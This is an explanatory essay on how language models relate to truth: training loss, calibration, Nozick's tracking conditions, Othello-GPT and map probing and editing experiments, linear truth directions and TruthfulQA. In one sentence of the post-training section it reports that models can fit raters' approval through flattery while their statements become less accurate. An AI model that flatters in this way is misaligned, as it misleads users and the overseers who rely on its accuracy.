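# Truth, plausibility and retrieval in language models

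## What it means for a language model to track truth

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to stretches of text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, and people regularly ask them factual questions about capitals, drug doses, court rulings and authorship. The answers are nearly always fluent and often right. Whether they are right *because of* the facts is a separate and harder question, since developers gave the program text rather than a list of facts to store.

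### Predicting the next token

Models work on tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes the core task as computing, from the tokens so far, a probability for every token that could come next. After "To be or not to", most of the probability should go to "be". To generate text, the program picks a likely token, appends it, and runs again on the longer sequence.

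Underneath is a neural network, a large number of simple arithmetic units joined by connections, each with an adjustable number called a weight. In training, a loss function scores every prediction, and an algorithm keeps nudging the weights in whatever direction lowers the loss. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) gives the standard formal statement. The probability of a whole sequence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each taken given the tokens before it:

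P(x₁, …, x_K) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · … · P(x_K | x₁, …, x_K₋₁)

The loss, known as cross-entropy, adds up the negative logarithms of those same factors over all the training text:

L = − Σ log P(x_k | x₁, …, x_k₋₁)

There is no further term. The formula contains tokens and probabilities, and truth doesn't appear in it.

Suppose a training document contains the sentence "The capital of Australia is Canberra", and the model had given "Canberra" (treated here as one token) a probability of 0.9. The loss at that point is −ln 0.9, about 0.1. Another document has the common mistake "Sydney" in the same place, and the model had given "Sydney" a probability of 0.05. The loss is then about 3.0, and the update makes "Sydney" more likely. If nine documents in ten have Canberra and one has Sydney, and nothing earlier in the text distinguishes them, the expected loss is −0.9 ln q − 0.1 ln(1 − q), where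 q is the probability of Canberra and 1 − q is the probability of Sydney. This is lowest at q = 0.9, so the best possible predictor still gives the wrong answer a probability of 0.1.

The training score rewards plausibility, meaning how well a text fits the patterns of the training data and the prompt, whether or not it is true. Krestnikov (2026) makes the same point in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*: "models compress text, not reality." OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that the training data has no true/false labels on its statements, only examples of fluent language. It uses "hallucination" to mean a plausible but false statement by a model.

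The 0.9 in the example is therefore the probability that a particular word comes next. Calibration is the agreement between the probability stated for or assigned to a statement and how often such statements are true. If a model assigns 80% to each of a hundred statements and about eighty of them are true, it is well calibrated on that set. The probability of the next word matches the probability that the statement is true only as far as the text is correct.

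Training on prediction alone produces a base model, which continues text well but follows instructions unreliably. Developers then post-train it on sample prompts with good responses, and after that on responses that people have ranked. Some also reward answers that pass a mechanical test, such as a proof checker or a suite of software tests. Post-training can make the model's statements more accurate, but only as far as the raters or tests reward accuracy. Reynolds (2026), in *Grounding Without Corrective Control*, points out that raters' approval is itself a target, which a model can fit closely while its statements become less accurate, as with flattery. A mechanical checker does better, but only on the questions it covers and only while it runs. A model that has learned arithmetic with a checker still has no way to verify today's sales figure.

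A language model's training objective shapes the trained model but does not fully describe what it can do. Millière and Buckner warn against inferring from "developers trained it to predict tokens" that "all it does is predict tokens", which they call the redescription fallacy.

### Why truth can still matter to prediction

People write encyclopedias, news reports and repair manuals largely to tell others how things are, and readers complain when the writers get it wrong. Thousands of people have independently written "Canberra" after "the capital of Australia is" because Canberra is the capital. Millière and Buckner describe the training corpus as causally shaped by human dealings with the world, so a program that fits the corpus well also captures a good deal of information about the world. *Truthful AI* (2021) concluded that language modelling makes systems "somewhat truthful by default"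 because it trains them to imitate what people would write.

Another reason a language model might track truth is that careful writers tend to be right about many things and careless writers wrong about many. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, propose that truthful and untruthful sources each share recognisable features, and that a model can learn the two groups from those features without any truth labels. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) argues that if true statements tend to appear near other true statements, a model can better predict later tokens by working out early in the passage whether the source is reliable. Representing truth would then lower the loss, even though the loss function has no term for truth.

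If a document lists capital cities and gets the first three wrong, a good predictor should put less probability on Canberra when the list reaches Australia than it would if the earlier entries were correct. Distinguishing true from false helps it continue the inaccurate list. A model may therefore separate truth from falsehood quite well and use that ability to produce falsehoods where they fit the context.

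What a model inherits from its training text is also only as good as the practice that produced the text. Reynolds gives the example of dense propaganda, which can leave statistical traces as durable as those of a literature built on measurement. A model trained on such propaganda picks up the effects of party discipline, or of whatever persuaded the audience.

### Three ways to the same sentence

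A system could arrive at the answer "Canberra is the capital of Australia" in at least three ways, and the user would see the same words each time.

What a language model can state from its weights, without consulting any document, is called parametric knowledge. According to *Language Models* (2023), an introductory guide, the closest a model comes to encoding a fact is through the information in its weights about which words tend to follow a partial sequence. The term "parametric knowledge" is misleading because it suggests a store of entries, and nobody can open an entry for Australia to see who wrote it and when. Reynolds argues more generally that particular names and strings may survive training, but training keeps no systematic link from a statement to an identifiable record with a source that someone could check today. The reader has only the sentence and perhaps a probability. Asking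 the model where it got the answer doesn't help much, because the same process generates the reply, and a reference can be as plausible and as false as any other output.

A system can also look up a record, such as a row in a government gazetteer. The row has an identifier, a date and an office responsible for it. If the row is wrong, a reader can report the error to that office, and once the office corrects it, the next lookup returns the new value. If there is no row, the lookup returns nothing. This is useful because a language model asked to generate the capital of a place that doesn't exist can still produce a plausible name.

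The system could also fetch a web page and have the model write the sentence with the page in front of it, which is known as retrieval-augmented generation. A reader can then follow a link to the page and check whether it supports the claim, meaning that it states or entails it. Support is useful but doesn't guarantee truth. If the page says Sydney is the capital of Australia, that claim is supported but false. Reynolds lists ways the fetching can go wrong, such as an out-of-date index, a passage cut in half, or a page that matches the question's wording but not its content. And since the sentence still comes from a next-token predictor, the model might have produced "Canberra" from its weights without using the page. To find out, one would have to change the page and see whether the answer changes.

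### Nozick's two conditions

"Would the answer change?" is the question at the centre of a well-known theory of knowledge. Nozick (1988), in *Knowledge and Scepticism*, an abridgement from his book of 1981, starts from the observation that a person can hold a true belief by luck, even a justified one. He adds two conditions. Write *p* for the claim:

- If *p* were not true, the person would not believe it.
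- If *p* were true, the person would believe it.

A belief "tracks the truth" if it meets both conditions. His example for the if-false condition concerns two people in an office. You have good evidence that the first owns a Ford, so you conclude that someone in the office does. The first person doesn't own one, but the second, a stranger, happens to. Your belief is true, but it fails the condition because you would still hold it if the stranger didn't own a Ford either. The if-true condition matters even when a belief is already true. Suppose newspapers correctly report a dictator's death, then all falsely deny it, and everyone who reads the denial believes it. One man misses the denial and keeps his true belief. It fails the condition because he would have lost it if he had read the denial, even though the dictator would still have been dead.

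Philosophers dispute whether language models have beliefs, so a definition of truth-tracking for models naturally replaces "believe" with "assert" or "output". A system tracks the truth of a claim when it would output the claim if the claim were true and would not output it if the claim were false.

A plausible answer can be true without tracking the truth. Reynolds uses the sentence "The sample contains 3.2 mg of lead". Suppose a user asks a model about a sample in a laboratory to which the model has no connection, and it produces that sentence because figures of that size are usual in such reports. Suppose also that 3.2 mg happens to be correct. The answer fails the if-false condition because the model has no information about the sample, so it would have given the same answer if the sample had contained 5.1 mg. It also fails the if-true condition because a slightly different prompt, or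 another random draw from the same probabilities, could easily have produced 2.8 mg for the same sample. A calibrated instrument reading 3.2 mg passes both conditions. The model and the instrument give the same true answer, but only the instrument's answer depends on the sample, and a reader can't tell this from the sentence alone.

The Canberra example is harder to judge because whether the if-false condition holds depends on how one imagines the claim being false. If Parliament had stayed in Melbourne, a century of writers would have named Melbourne as the capital, and a model trained on their text would very probably name it too. By that test, the answer tracks the fact. But if Parliament moved the capital next month, a model with fixed weights and no search would keep answering Canberra indefinitely. Reynolds distinguishes derivative answerability, where past corrections in the text constrain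 the output, from live answerability, where a new discrepancy can still affect it. He uses "truth-tracking" more loosely than Nozick does, to cover any patterned support for getting things right. A lookup or a fetched page can make live answerability possible, provided that somebody keeps the record current.

Wording complicates the if-true condition. *Defining Knowledge* (Fierro, Dhar and colleagues, 2024) notes that a model may complete "The capital of Germany is" with Berlin, and "The city which is the capital of Germany is called" with Hamburg. Whether this counts as a failure to track depends on a refinement in the 1981 book, which holds the method of forming the belief fixed. For example, a grandmother who sees that her grandson is well tracks his health by looking, even if the family would have lied to her had he been ill. The Berlin answer may pass if a model's method is its weights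 with that exact prompt, but not if the method is its weights with any reasonable wording. The broader reading seems more useful, since users phrase the same question in different ways.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* reports that most epistemologists now reject the if-false condition, which they call sensitivity, as a requirement for knowledge. Under this condition, George can know he has hands but not that he isn't a handless victim of a deceiving demon, because if he were one, he would still think he wasn't. Many epistemologists prefer a different condition, safety, which requires the claim to be true in all nearby situations where he believes it. The dispute matters less here, because this section uses tracking to describe a connection between facts and outputs, without deciding whether that connection amounts to knowledge.

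### Four questions to put to each case

Saying that a model "has the truth" can mean several things, and one can be true without the others. Four questions distinguish them, and they apply to each of the nine cases that follow.

Training may give a model an internal organisation that matches some part of the world, or that separates true statements from false ones. We call this truth-like structure, though the match may not hold everywhere.

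One question is whether the model marks statements as true or false, meaning that it has an internal state that differs between the two. Researchers look for such a state with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, which are the numbers the network computes as it processes text. Millière and Buckner's information condition requires that the state reliably carry information about what it supposedly represents. However, a probe can also succeed by picking up something that merely correlates with truth, such as familiar phrasing.

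Their use condition requires that the model's output follow that mark, and testing this takes an intervention. In their grammar example, if a state encodes that the subject of a sentence is plural, removing that information should make the model get the verb wrong. By the same logic, if a mark for falsehood governs what a model produces, altering the mark should change the answer or replace it with an abstention, such as "I don't know". As the list of wrong capitals illustrates, a mark can also steer the output away from the truth.

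Verification means checking a claim against something independent of the model that produced it. Sampling the same model five times and taking the majority answer measures its agreement with itself, and all five answers can share one mistake. Reynolds suggests a practical measure of independence that counts both how often the checker repeats the generator's errors and how often it interferes with correct answers. A second model trained on much the same text might do badly on this measure. A gazetteer would probably do well for claims about places, unless its compilers had copied the entry from a chatbot.

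## A model trained on game moves that represents the board

Two people play Othello on an eight-by-eight board. Four discs start in the middle, two black and two white, and black moves first. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the player's colour, and the trapped discs change colour. A disc can change colour several times in a game, so working out the position from a list of moves requires replaying the game.

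Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer, the type of neural network behind today's chat assistants, only on lists of Othello moves. Their model, Othello-GPT, has a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square outside the middle four. They trained it on the usual task of predicting the next token, using 20 million games of random legal moves. The training data did not include the board, the rules or the fact that square C4 lies next to B4.

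On games outside the training set, the model's top predicted move was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. To check for memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any game that began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. That removed about a quarter of all possible games, but the error rate was only 0.02%.

### Reading the board

The network might keep track of the board, or it might rely on many patterns in the move lists. Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the network's activations at a given point in the game. Always guessing "empty" is wrong about 47% of the time. A linear probe, which only takes weighted sums of the activations, never got below 20% error. A slightly more flexible probe, itself a small neural network, had 1.7% error on the seventh of the model's eight layers.

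The evidence for an internal board is the drop in the probe's error from about 26% on a network with random weights to 1.7% on the trained one. The same flexible probe could predict some squares from the random network because even a random network preserves some information about which moves have occurred. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, argues that every probe score should be compared with what simple features of the input already predict. In Othello, a program that remembered who had placed each disc and never changed its colour would get many squares right.

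Li and colleagues concluded that the network had no simple linear representation of the board. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that this conclusion depended on how the squares were labelled. When they trained linear probes to classify squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty", relative to the player whose turn it was rather than by colour, accuracy rose from about 75% to 99.6%. A direction in the activations that represents "mine" corresponds to black on one turn and white on the next, so no fixed weighted sum can read it as "black". The relative labels also suit the game, since both players follow the same rule about trapping the other's discs.

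Yuan and Søgaard (*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, 2025) trained seven language models, from GPT-2 to Qwen2.5, on Othello. They reported up to 99% accuracy in linking the models' internal features to the board without labelled examples, and the features were very similar across models.

### Changing the board

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives newcomers an analogy. While playing a board game, you hear someone call out moves, nearly all of them legal, and you later find a grid of two kinds of seeds that shows the exact position. This suggests that the caller has been using the seeds, though they could be a by-product. You could find out by moving one seed and listening for a different call.

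Li and colleagues did the equivalent with Othello-GPT. They picked one square in a game in progress, for example a white disc on E6, and adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe classified the square as black. They didn't change the list of moves. They repeated the edit at every layer from the fourth to the last, because later layers also use activations that the edit hasn't changed, and this can undo it.

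For an altered board with N legal moves, they took the model's N most probable moves and counted both the illegal moves included and the legal ones left out. Over 1,000 cases, the model averaged 2.68 errors against the altered board before the edit and 0.12 after it. In another 1,000 cases, the altered boards could not arise in any legal game, and average errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The model can't have memorised what follows those positions, because no training game reached them.

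This editing result is stronger evidence than any probe score. The move list determines the board, so activations could carry information about the board without it affecting the output, and a flexible probe could compute part of the board itself. The edit changes only the internal board and leaves the input moves the same, and the model's predictions then follow the edited board rather than the one those moves produced. Nanda and colleagues got the same result with a simpler edit, adding one vector in the "mine" or "yours" direction, which cut errors from 2.72 to 0.10.

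Researchers can also strengthen the evidence from a probe without editing the model. Communications of the ACM's *Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding* describes a test by Charles Jin, who trained a model on programs for a simulated robot. He changed the meanings of the programming language to see whether his probe would adapt, as it might if it were doing the task by itself. The probe did not adapt, which helps rule out one false positive but doesn't establish that the model uses the information the probe reads.

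The model seems to have more than one way to find legal moves, so a successful edit to its representation of the board doesn't show that it uses only the board. Nanda and colleagues compared the layer at which the full board first became readable with the layer at which the legal moves did. From about the middle of the game, the moves sometimes became readable first, and this happened more often towards the end. With few empty squares left, most of them legal, a simpler rule may be enough. Yet editing the board in these late positions still changed the predictions, with 0.112 errors against 1.988 without the edit.

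### Good directions and an impossible map

Othello-GPT's success encouraged the idea that a model trained to predict sequences learns a usable model of what produced them. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, tested this idea on a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gave an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions between them. Some models learned from shortest paths between the start and end points of real taxi journeys, some from shortest paths with the street lengths slightly altered, and some from random walks.

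The models did very well on the usual tests. Nearly every predicted turn was legal, and 97% of the routes from the shortest-path model were the true shortest route. But legal next steps are weak evidence that a model represents the map or board. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game where players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 deep. A model that picks a column at random, with no record of the board, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions because the columns are rarely full.

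They therefore looked further ahead. If two routes reach the same intersection and have the same destination, any valid continuation of one is also valid for the other. Their compression score measures how well a model follows this rule, with 1 as a perfect score. They also added detours by replacing some of the model's turns with random legal ones that still left a route to the destination.

| Training routes | Intersection read by probe | Compression score | Valid routes, no detours | Valid, 10% of turns replaced | Valid, 75% replaced |
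|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 91% | 0.10 | 99% | 8% | 0% |
| Altered shortest paths | 92% | 0.05 | 96% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 99% | 0.50 | 99% | 100% | 74% |

A driver with a street map would still reach the destination if one turn in ten were wrong. The shortest-path model almost never did, even though a probe could identify its current intersection 91% of the time on ordinary routes.

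Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map that each model's routes implied, keeping the real intersections and using real streets wherever they could. Even the random-walk model's map contained streets pointing in impossible directions and flyovers crossing other streets. As a control, they inserted random errors into correct routes at the same rate as the model's own errors. The map drawn from those routes was much closer to Manhattan, so random errors don't explain the distortions in the model's map.

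The same tests supported the original Othello result. Othello-GPT passed them when trained on random games but failed when trained on championship games. As with the taxis, the model learned more of the structure from random data than from purposeful human play, perhaps because random data includes situations that good players and sensible drivers avoid.

### Accurate orbits without a law of force

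In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated 10 million solar systems using Newton's laws and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict each planet's next position. On new systems, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the positions (R² above 0.9999).

Kepler could also predict orbits from their shapes, before Newton found the law of force that explains them. To see whether the model was more like Kepler or Newton, the researchers fine-tuned it (trained it further on a small amount of new data) to output the gravitational force on a planet. The correct force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The model predicted the forces poorly. The researchers searched for the formula that best fitted its outputs on each of five samples of solar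 systems, and got a different formula each time. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which leaves out the distance and the second mass. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law every time.

The test is hard because the force depends on the planet's mass, and the planet's path reveals almost nothing about that mass. The mass cancels out of the planet's acceleration, so it barely affects the path around a much heavier sun. This may explain some of the failure. But distance can be calculated from the positions, and three of the five formulas leave it out.

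### World model or local rules

The dispute is over what these networks learn. On the "world model" view, a model keeps one representation of the current situation, updates it as tokens arrive, and uses it to make predictions. On the other view, the model has many local rules, each tied to a familiar pattern, which together give the right answer on familiar data. Vafa and colleagues' orbit study cites a 2024 analysis of Othello-GPT that describes its computations as a "bag of heuristics" rather than a coherent world model.

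For Othello, the two descriptions overlap. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) summarises the usual account, in which the network first updates its internal board and then uses it to predict legal moves. The 2024 analysis found a neuron that applies a local rule, firing after a disc has trapped others and updating the board accordingly. A set of such rules amounts to something like a world model if they all update the same board and the predictions depend on that board. The editing experiments suggest that both conditions largely hold in Othello-GPT.

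It is less clear whether the board carries over to new tasks. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned Othello models on small sets of labels that depended only on the position. They then checked whether the models gave the same answer for different move lists that led to the same board. Their pre-trained transformer scored 0.70, where 1 is perfect, and one that started from random weights scored 0.71. When they fine-tuned models to output the board itself, the boards often had wrong squares but allowed exactly the same next moves as the true position. The models seemed to group positions by their legal next moves.

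Behaviour alone can't show whether a model has a coherent map or only rules tied to familiar routes, because a model with a good map may still lose track of its position. A better test would be to correct only the model's internal record of its position in a case where it goes wrong, then see whether it makes the right moves, including in places unlike the training data. A model with a coherent map should do so, whereas a model with only route-specific rules has no general record of position to correct.

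Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an activation pattern for each intersection in the taxi model trained on random walks. They could read the current position with at least 90% accuracy at 99.6% of intersections. They then took two intersections one move away from the same destination, each needing a different move, and replaced the pattern for the first with the pattern for the second. In 93% of 200 cases, the model chose the move that was right from the second intersection. It never did so without an edit, and did so in 8% of cases when they used randomly chosen intersection patterns instead.

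The model's routes implied an impossible map because its patterns for thousands of intersections share a small part of the activations and can interfere with one another. Far into a long ride, with the destination still distant, the pattern for the true position weakens, others interfere, and the model may make a turn that is legal only at another intersection. The test journeys made this more likely because their start and end points were a median of 32 moves apart, compared with 9 in training. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) had already changed the test pairs to avoid mistaking failures of long-range planning for errors in the map.

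When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the model's representation of the correct position after every move, the share of rides without illegal turns rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, and the success rate with deliberately awkward detours rose from 63.1% to 71.9%. The compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69. These gains are partial, so either the repair is imperfect or the model has problems besides losing its place. The 2024 verdict on the random-walk model was still too harsh, because the incoherent map drawn from its routes didn't show that its internal map was incoherent.

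In the shortest-path model, by contrast, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably read the position at only 12.7% of intersections. That model gave the best directions, but it completed none of the awkward detours, and "local rules" still looks like the better description of it. They also found that the random-walk model gives similar but distinguishable patterns to intersections with the same legal turns. A model can therefore have a map and still group situations by what may come next, as the Othello models seemed to do.

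### Legal moves and true reports

Othello-GPT's representation of the board is a strong form of truth-like structure, and the model's output depends on it. The representation is easy to check, since a short program can replay the moves and compute the correct board without the model. But every game in the training data followed the rules, and a legal list of moves fully determines the position, so the model never had to tell true reports from false ones to represent the board.

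Suppose a scorekeeper writes F4 for black's first move when black actually played E3. Both are legal openings. Given the scoresheet, Othello-GPT would represent the board with a disc on F4, because its internal board follows the recorded moves. In Nozick's terms, it tracks what those moves imply. Whether it also tracks the actual game depends on how reliably the scorekeeper records it.

The mistake might be noticed later, if a move that was legal on the table is illegal on the recorded board. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) studied how Othello-GPT's activations respond to illegal moves. Linear probes separated legal from illegal moves and also distinguished kinds of violation, such as playing on an occupied square. A cruder signal, based on how far the activations shifted from one move to the next, needed no labels. It ranked a random illegal move above a random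 legal one about 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

This signal is the closest this case comes to a mark for error, but it falls short of a mark for falsehood. An illegal move is unlike anything in the training data, so the signal may reflect unfamiliarity. The false F4 would not trigger it, because F4 is an ordinary opening move. Cao and colleagues left causal tests for later work, so nobody yet knows whether the model uses the signal.

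## A small transformer that learns to separate true statements from false ones

Ordinary text, unlike Othello-GPT's training games, contains errors, usually unlabeled, such as wrong capitals and birthplaces. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (October 2025), Shauli Ravfogel and colleagues built a small version of this problem to test whether and how a model would learn to separate true statements from false ones without labels.

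They start from what they call the truth co-occurrence hypothesis: in natural text, true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, a page containing the claim that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most pages to also contain the claim that the Earth is flat.

Each training example in the artificial data has four tokens: a subject, an attribute, a second subject and a second attribute. The tokens are arbitrary symbols, but an example is analogous to "France, Paris, Japan, Tokyo". Every subject has one correct attribute. With probability ρ, the truth rate, both attributes in an example are correct. Otherwise the data generator draws both at random from the full list, which might give "France, Rome, Japan, Lima". The model receives only the four tokens, with no label for whether the attributes are correct or random.

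### What one hidden bit is worth

Suppose a model has memorised every correct attribute and must predict the last token, after "Japan". Let n be the number of possible attributes, which we assume is large. Logarithms are to base 2, so the loss is in bits.

A model that ignores the first pair has to hedge. Its best option is to give Tokyo a probability of about ρ and spread the remaining 1 − ρ evenly over the list. Its average loss is then

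−ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log((1 − ρ)/n) = H(ρ) + (1 − ρ) log n

where H(ρ) = −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ). This quantity is the binary entropy, which measures the uncertainty of a yes-or-no event with probability ρ.

If a model is given the hidden bit that marks an example as true or false, it predicts Tokyo with certainty in a true example and has zero loss. In a false one it can only give every attribute a probability of 1/n, so its loss is log n. Its average loss is therefore (1 − ρ) log n, exactly H(ρ) less than without the bit. The first pair reveals the bit almost perfectly, because "France, Rome" can only come from a false example and a random draw produces "France, Paris" with probability only 1/n.

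With 1,024 attributes and a truth rate ρ of 0.8, the loss falls by about 0.72 bits, from about 2.72 to 2. The reduction is largest at ρ = 0.5, where it is a full bit. At ρ = 0.99 it is only about 0.08 bits, because a model that always treats the text as true is rarely wrong.

### How a match shortens a vector

The derivation shows that marking truth would help the model, but not that the model will learn to do it in training. To see how a network might learn this, Ravfogel and colleagues studied a transformer with a single attention layer, the component that lets each position collect information from earlier ones. They fixed the attention so that each position takes a plain average over the tokens so far. The network learns what each token contributes to that average, and a normalisation step then rescales the resulting vector to a standard length.

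After training, the token "France" adds a component for Paris, the attribute the network has memorised, and subtracts a component for France. The token "Paris" subtracts the Paris component and adds the France component, so the contributions cancel when the two tokens appear together. After "France, Rome", nothing cancels, because the vector contains plus Paris, minus France, minus Rome and plus Italy.

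The contributions need not be equally strong. Suppose a subject removes itself with strength α₁ and adds its attribute with strength β₁, while an attribute adds its subject with strength α₂ and removes itself with strength β₂. The squared length of what remains is

- (α₁ − α₂)² + (β₁ − β₂)² after a matching pair
- α₁² + α₂² + β₁² + β₂² after a mismatch

The mismatch is larger by 2α₁α₂ + 2β₁β₂, which is positive whenever all four strengths are positive. If all four strengths equal 1, the match leaves 0 and the mismatch leaves 4.

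Suppose the rest of the vector, including a component of size 1 for Tokyo, has a squared length of 4. After a match, the whole vector has length 2, and dividing by that length reduces the Tokyo component to 0.5. After a mismatch, the length is √8, about 2.8, and the same component becomes 0.35. Larger gaps between these scores produce more concentrated probabilities, so the network assigns Tokyo a higher probability after a true first pair. A mismatch also leaves the recalled "Paris" in the vector, tied with Tokyo for the highest score.

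Normalisation also lets a linear probe detect the difference. Before that step, the vectors for "France, Paris" and "Italy, Rome" add up to the same total as those for "France, Rome" and "Italy, Paris", because both totals come from the same four tokens. A linear probe therefore gives the two true pairs the same combined score as the two false ones, so it can't place both true pairs above a threshold and both false pairs below it. Dividing each vector by its own length makes the totals differ. One component, which only records the position in the sequence, was the same for every pair and is now larger for the true ones, so a probe could separate them using that component alone.

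### Memorising first, separating later

Ravfogel and colleagues then trained all the parameters of a one-layer model, using 512 subjects, 512 attributes and a truth rate of 0.99. The model memorised the facts within 1,000 batches of 128 examples. At that stage it gave the correct second attribute a probability near 1 whether the first pair was true or false. A linear probe could not separate examples with a true first pair from those with a false one until about 7,500 batches, when the separation appeared abruptly. Around the same time, the probability the model gave the correct attribute after a false pair fell.

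The order makes sense because a network can't compare a statement with a memory it doesn't yet have. The delay isn't surprising either, since the saving at this truth rate is 0.08 bits and only about 10,000 of the roughly one million examples the model had seen by then were false.

At a truth rate of 0.999, the separation took longer but still appeared. It did not appear when all the examples were true, because the model learned to attend to the second subject and ignore the first pair. The simpler network with fixed attention, however, developed the separation even from purely true data. Small transformers trained on pairs of English sentences, such as statements about where people work, went through the same two phases.

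The researchers also examined training checkpoints of a larger model, Pythia-6.9B, which learned from ordinary web text. They measured the probe by AUROC, a score for how well a classifier ranks true above false, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Between step 3,000 and step 143,000, the share of test facts the model could complete rose from 24% to 88%, and the probe's score rose from 0.59 to 0.83. The separation started while the model was still memorising, so the phases overlapped. Normalisation did not seem to produce the separation, and the signal built up gradually over many layers. The cancellation mechanism is best read as one way a network can separate true statements from false ones, as there is no evidence yet that Pythia uses it.

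### False sentences in front of Llama

The hypothesis also predicts that if falsehoods cluster in the training text, a few false sentences should lower a pretrained model's confidence in a true continuation. Ravfogel and colleagues tested Meta's Llama-3-8B on statements about which language a person speaks. After two false sentences, the probability of the correct language was about 4.6 times lower than after two true ones.

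A linear probe separated true from false statements with over 95% accuracy in the middle and later layers. The researchers averaged the activations for true statements and for false statements, then added three times the difference to the model's activations at layer 11. This tended to raise the probability of the correct language even after false sentences.

The steering result suggests that the direction separating true statements from false ones also influences the model's answer, and that false context moves the answer away from what the model has stored. A comparison with random directions of the same size, like the control in the taxi experiments, would strengthen this evidence. The next section discusses whether one such direction works across many topics and phrasings.

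### When the common answer is the false one

In the four-token data, "correct" means the attribute that training pairs with a subject most often. If the generator paired France with Rome in 99% of examples, the same derivation would hold. The network would memorise Rome, "France, Rome" would cancel, and a probe would classify "France, Paris" as false. The network detects a mismatch between a statement and its memory, but that memory comes from the same training text, so the comparison does not verify that the statement is true.

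Frequency is a good stand-in for truth when most writers get a fact right, as they do with Canberra, but it fails for popular misconceptions. In the four-token world, a careful source that corrected a common myth would produce a mismatch, and the network would become less confident about whatever that source said next.

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tests for this weakness with 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a false belief, on subjects including health, law and superstition. The questions are meant to elicit what the paper calls imitative falsehoods, which are false answers that a model gives because they are likely in its training text. The best model tested, a version of GPT-3, answered 58% of the questions truthfully, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. The largest models in a family were generally the least truthful. For example,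 when asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 answered that you smash a mirror, while the largest answered that you get seven years of bad luck.

Some of this effect comes from the test's design. For just over half of the questions, Lin and colleagues discarded drafts that the largest GPT-3 consistently got right, which biased the test against that model. They also scored "No comment" as truthful, which favours models that say little. Only 21% of the best model's answers were both true and informative. But truthfulness also declined with size in a family of models they hadn't used for filtering, and larger models did better on questions with the same wording pattern but no misconception. These results are what one would expect if the larger models had learned the misconceptions more thoroughly.

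These results are for models from 2021. According to Joshi and colleagues, a 2022 follow-up found that truthfulness rose again beyond a certain model size. A more recent test suggests that the underlying problem remains. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) gives models example claims that are obviously true or false, such as the false claim that the Renaissance began in Japan. It then tests them on common misconceptions and on surprising truths, such as that a day on Mercury is longer than its year. A model that had learned only what sounds true would do badly. During pre-training, models switched back and forth between following truth and following what sounds true, so more training didn't steadily improve them.

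Krestnikov removed frequency as a factor. He trained models from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He then measured what share of the probability went to the correct solution, counting every wrong solution that his error generator could have produced. A model that only copied frequencies would score 50%. (Comparing the correct solution with a single wrong one would be misleading. If an error can take ten forms, a model that copies frequencies gives each of them 5% and the correct solution 50%, and so appears to prefer the truth.)

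When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters gave the correct solutions a 59.0% share, while smaller models showed no preference. When the errors all followed one consistent false rule, the share was between 43.5% and 48.8% at every model size, falling below 50% because the false solutions were slightly shorter. However, the correct solutions got 55.6% when the errors followed one false rule of a different construction. The advantage of truth looks modest when true and false solutions are equally common, and in the main tests it depended on the errors being random.

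This matters for the four-token experiment because its false attributes are uniformly random, and random errors should be the easiest to tell from the truth. A misconception is closer to Krestnikov's consistent rule, since thousands of people repeat the same wrong answer. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that real-world false claims don't follow a uniform distribution.

### Sources that share a persona

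A model might still recognise a rare truth if it could tell that the sources stating it were reliable. The persona hypothesis of Joshi and colleagues builds on this idea. It proposes that truthful sources, which they call agents, share enough features to form a group, called a persona. A model that infers the persona from the context can then answer as a member of that group would, even on topics the context doesn't cover.

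They tested this on *TruthfulQA* with Alpaca, an early instruction-following model. A probe using only Alpaca's activations on the question could predict whether its answer would be truthful, with an F1 score (a standard measure of classification) of about 65%. They then fine-tuned Alpaca on correct answers to some of the questions and tested it on others that shared no facts with them. The share of its answers judged truthful rose from 39% to 74% with an automated grader, and from 32% to 58% with human graders. Fine-tuning on ordinary trivia didn't produce a similar gain. The training questions couldn't have supplied the test answers, so the model must already have had many of them, alongside the misconceptions it had been giving.

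Part of the gain may come simply from the model learning to say "no" more often. As Joshi and colleagues note, many of the questions contain a false assumption, so "no" is often the right answer. On a separate set of misconceptions, truthful answers rose only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error. Fine-tuning on *false* answers had a clearer effect, lowering the figure to 31%.

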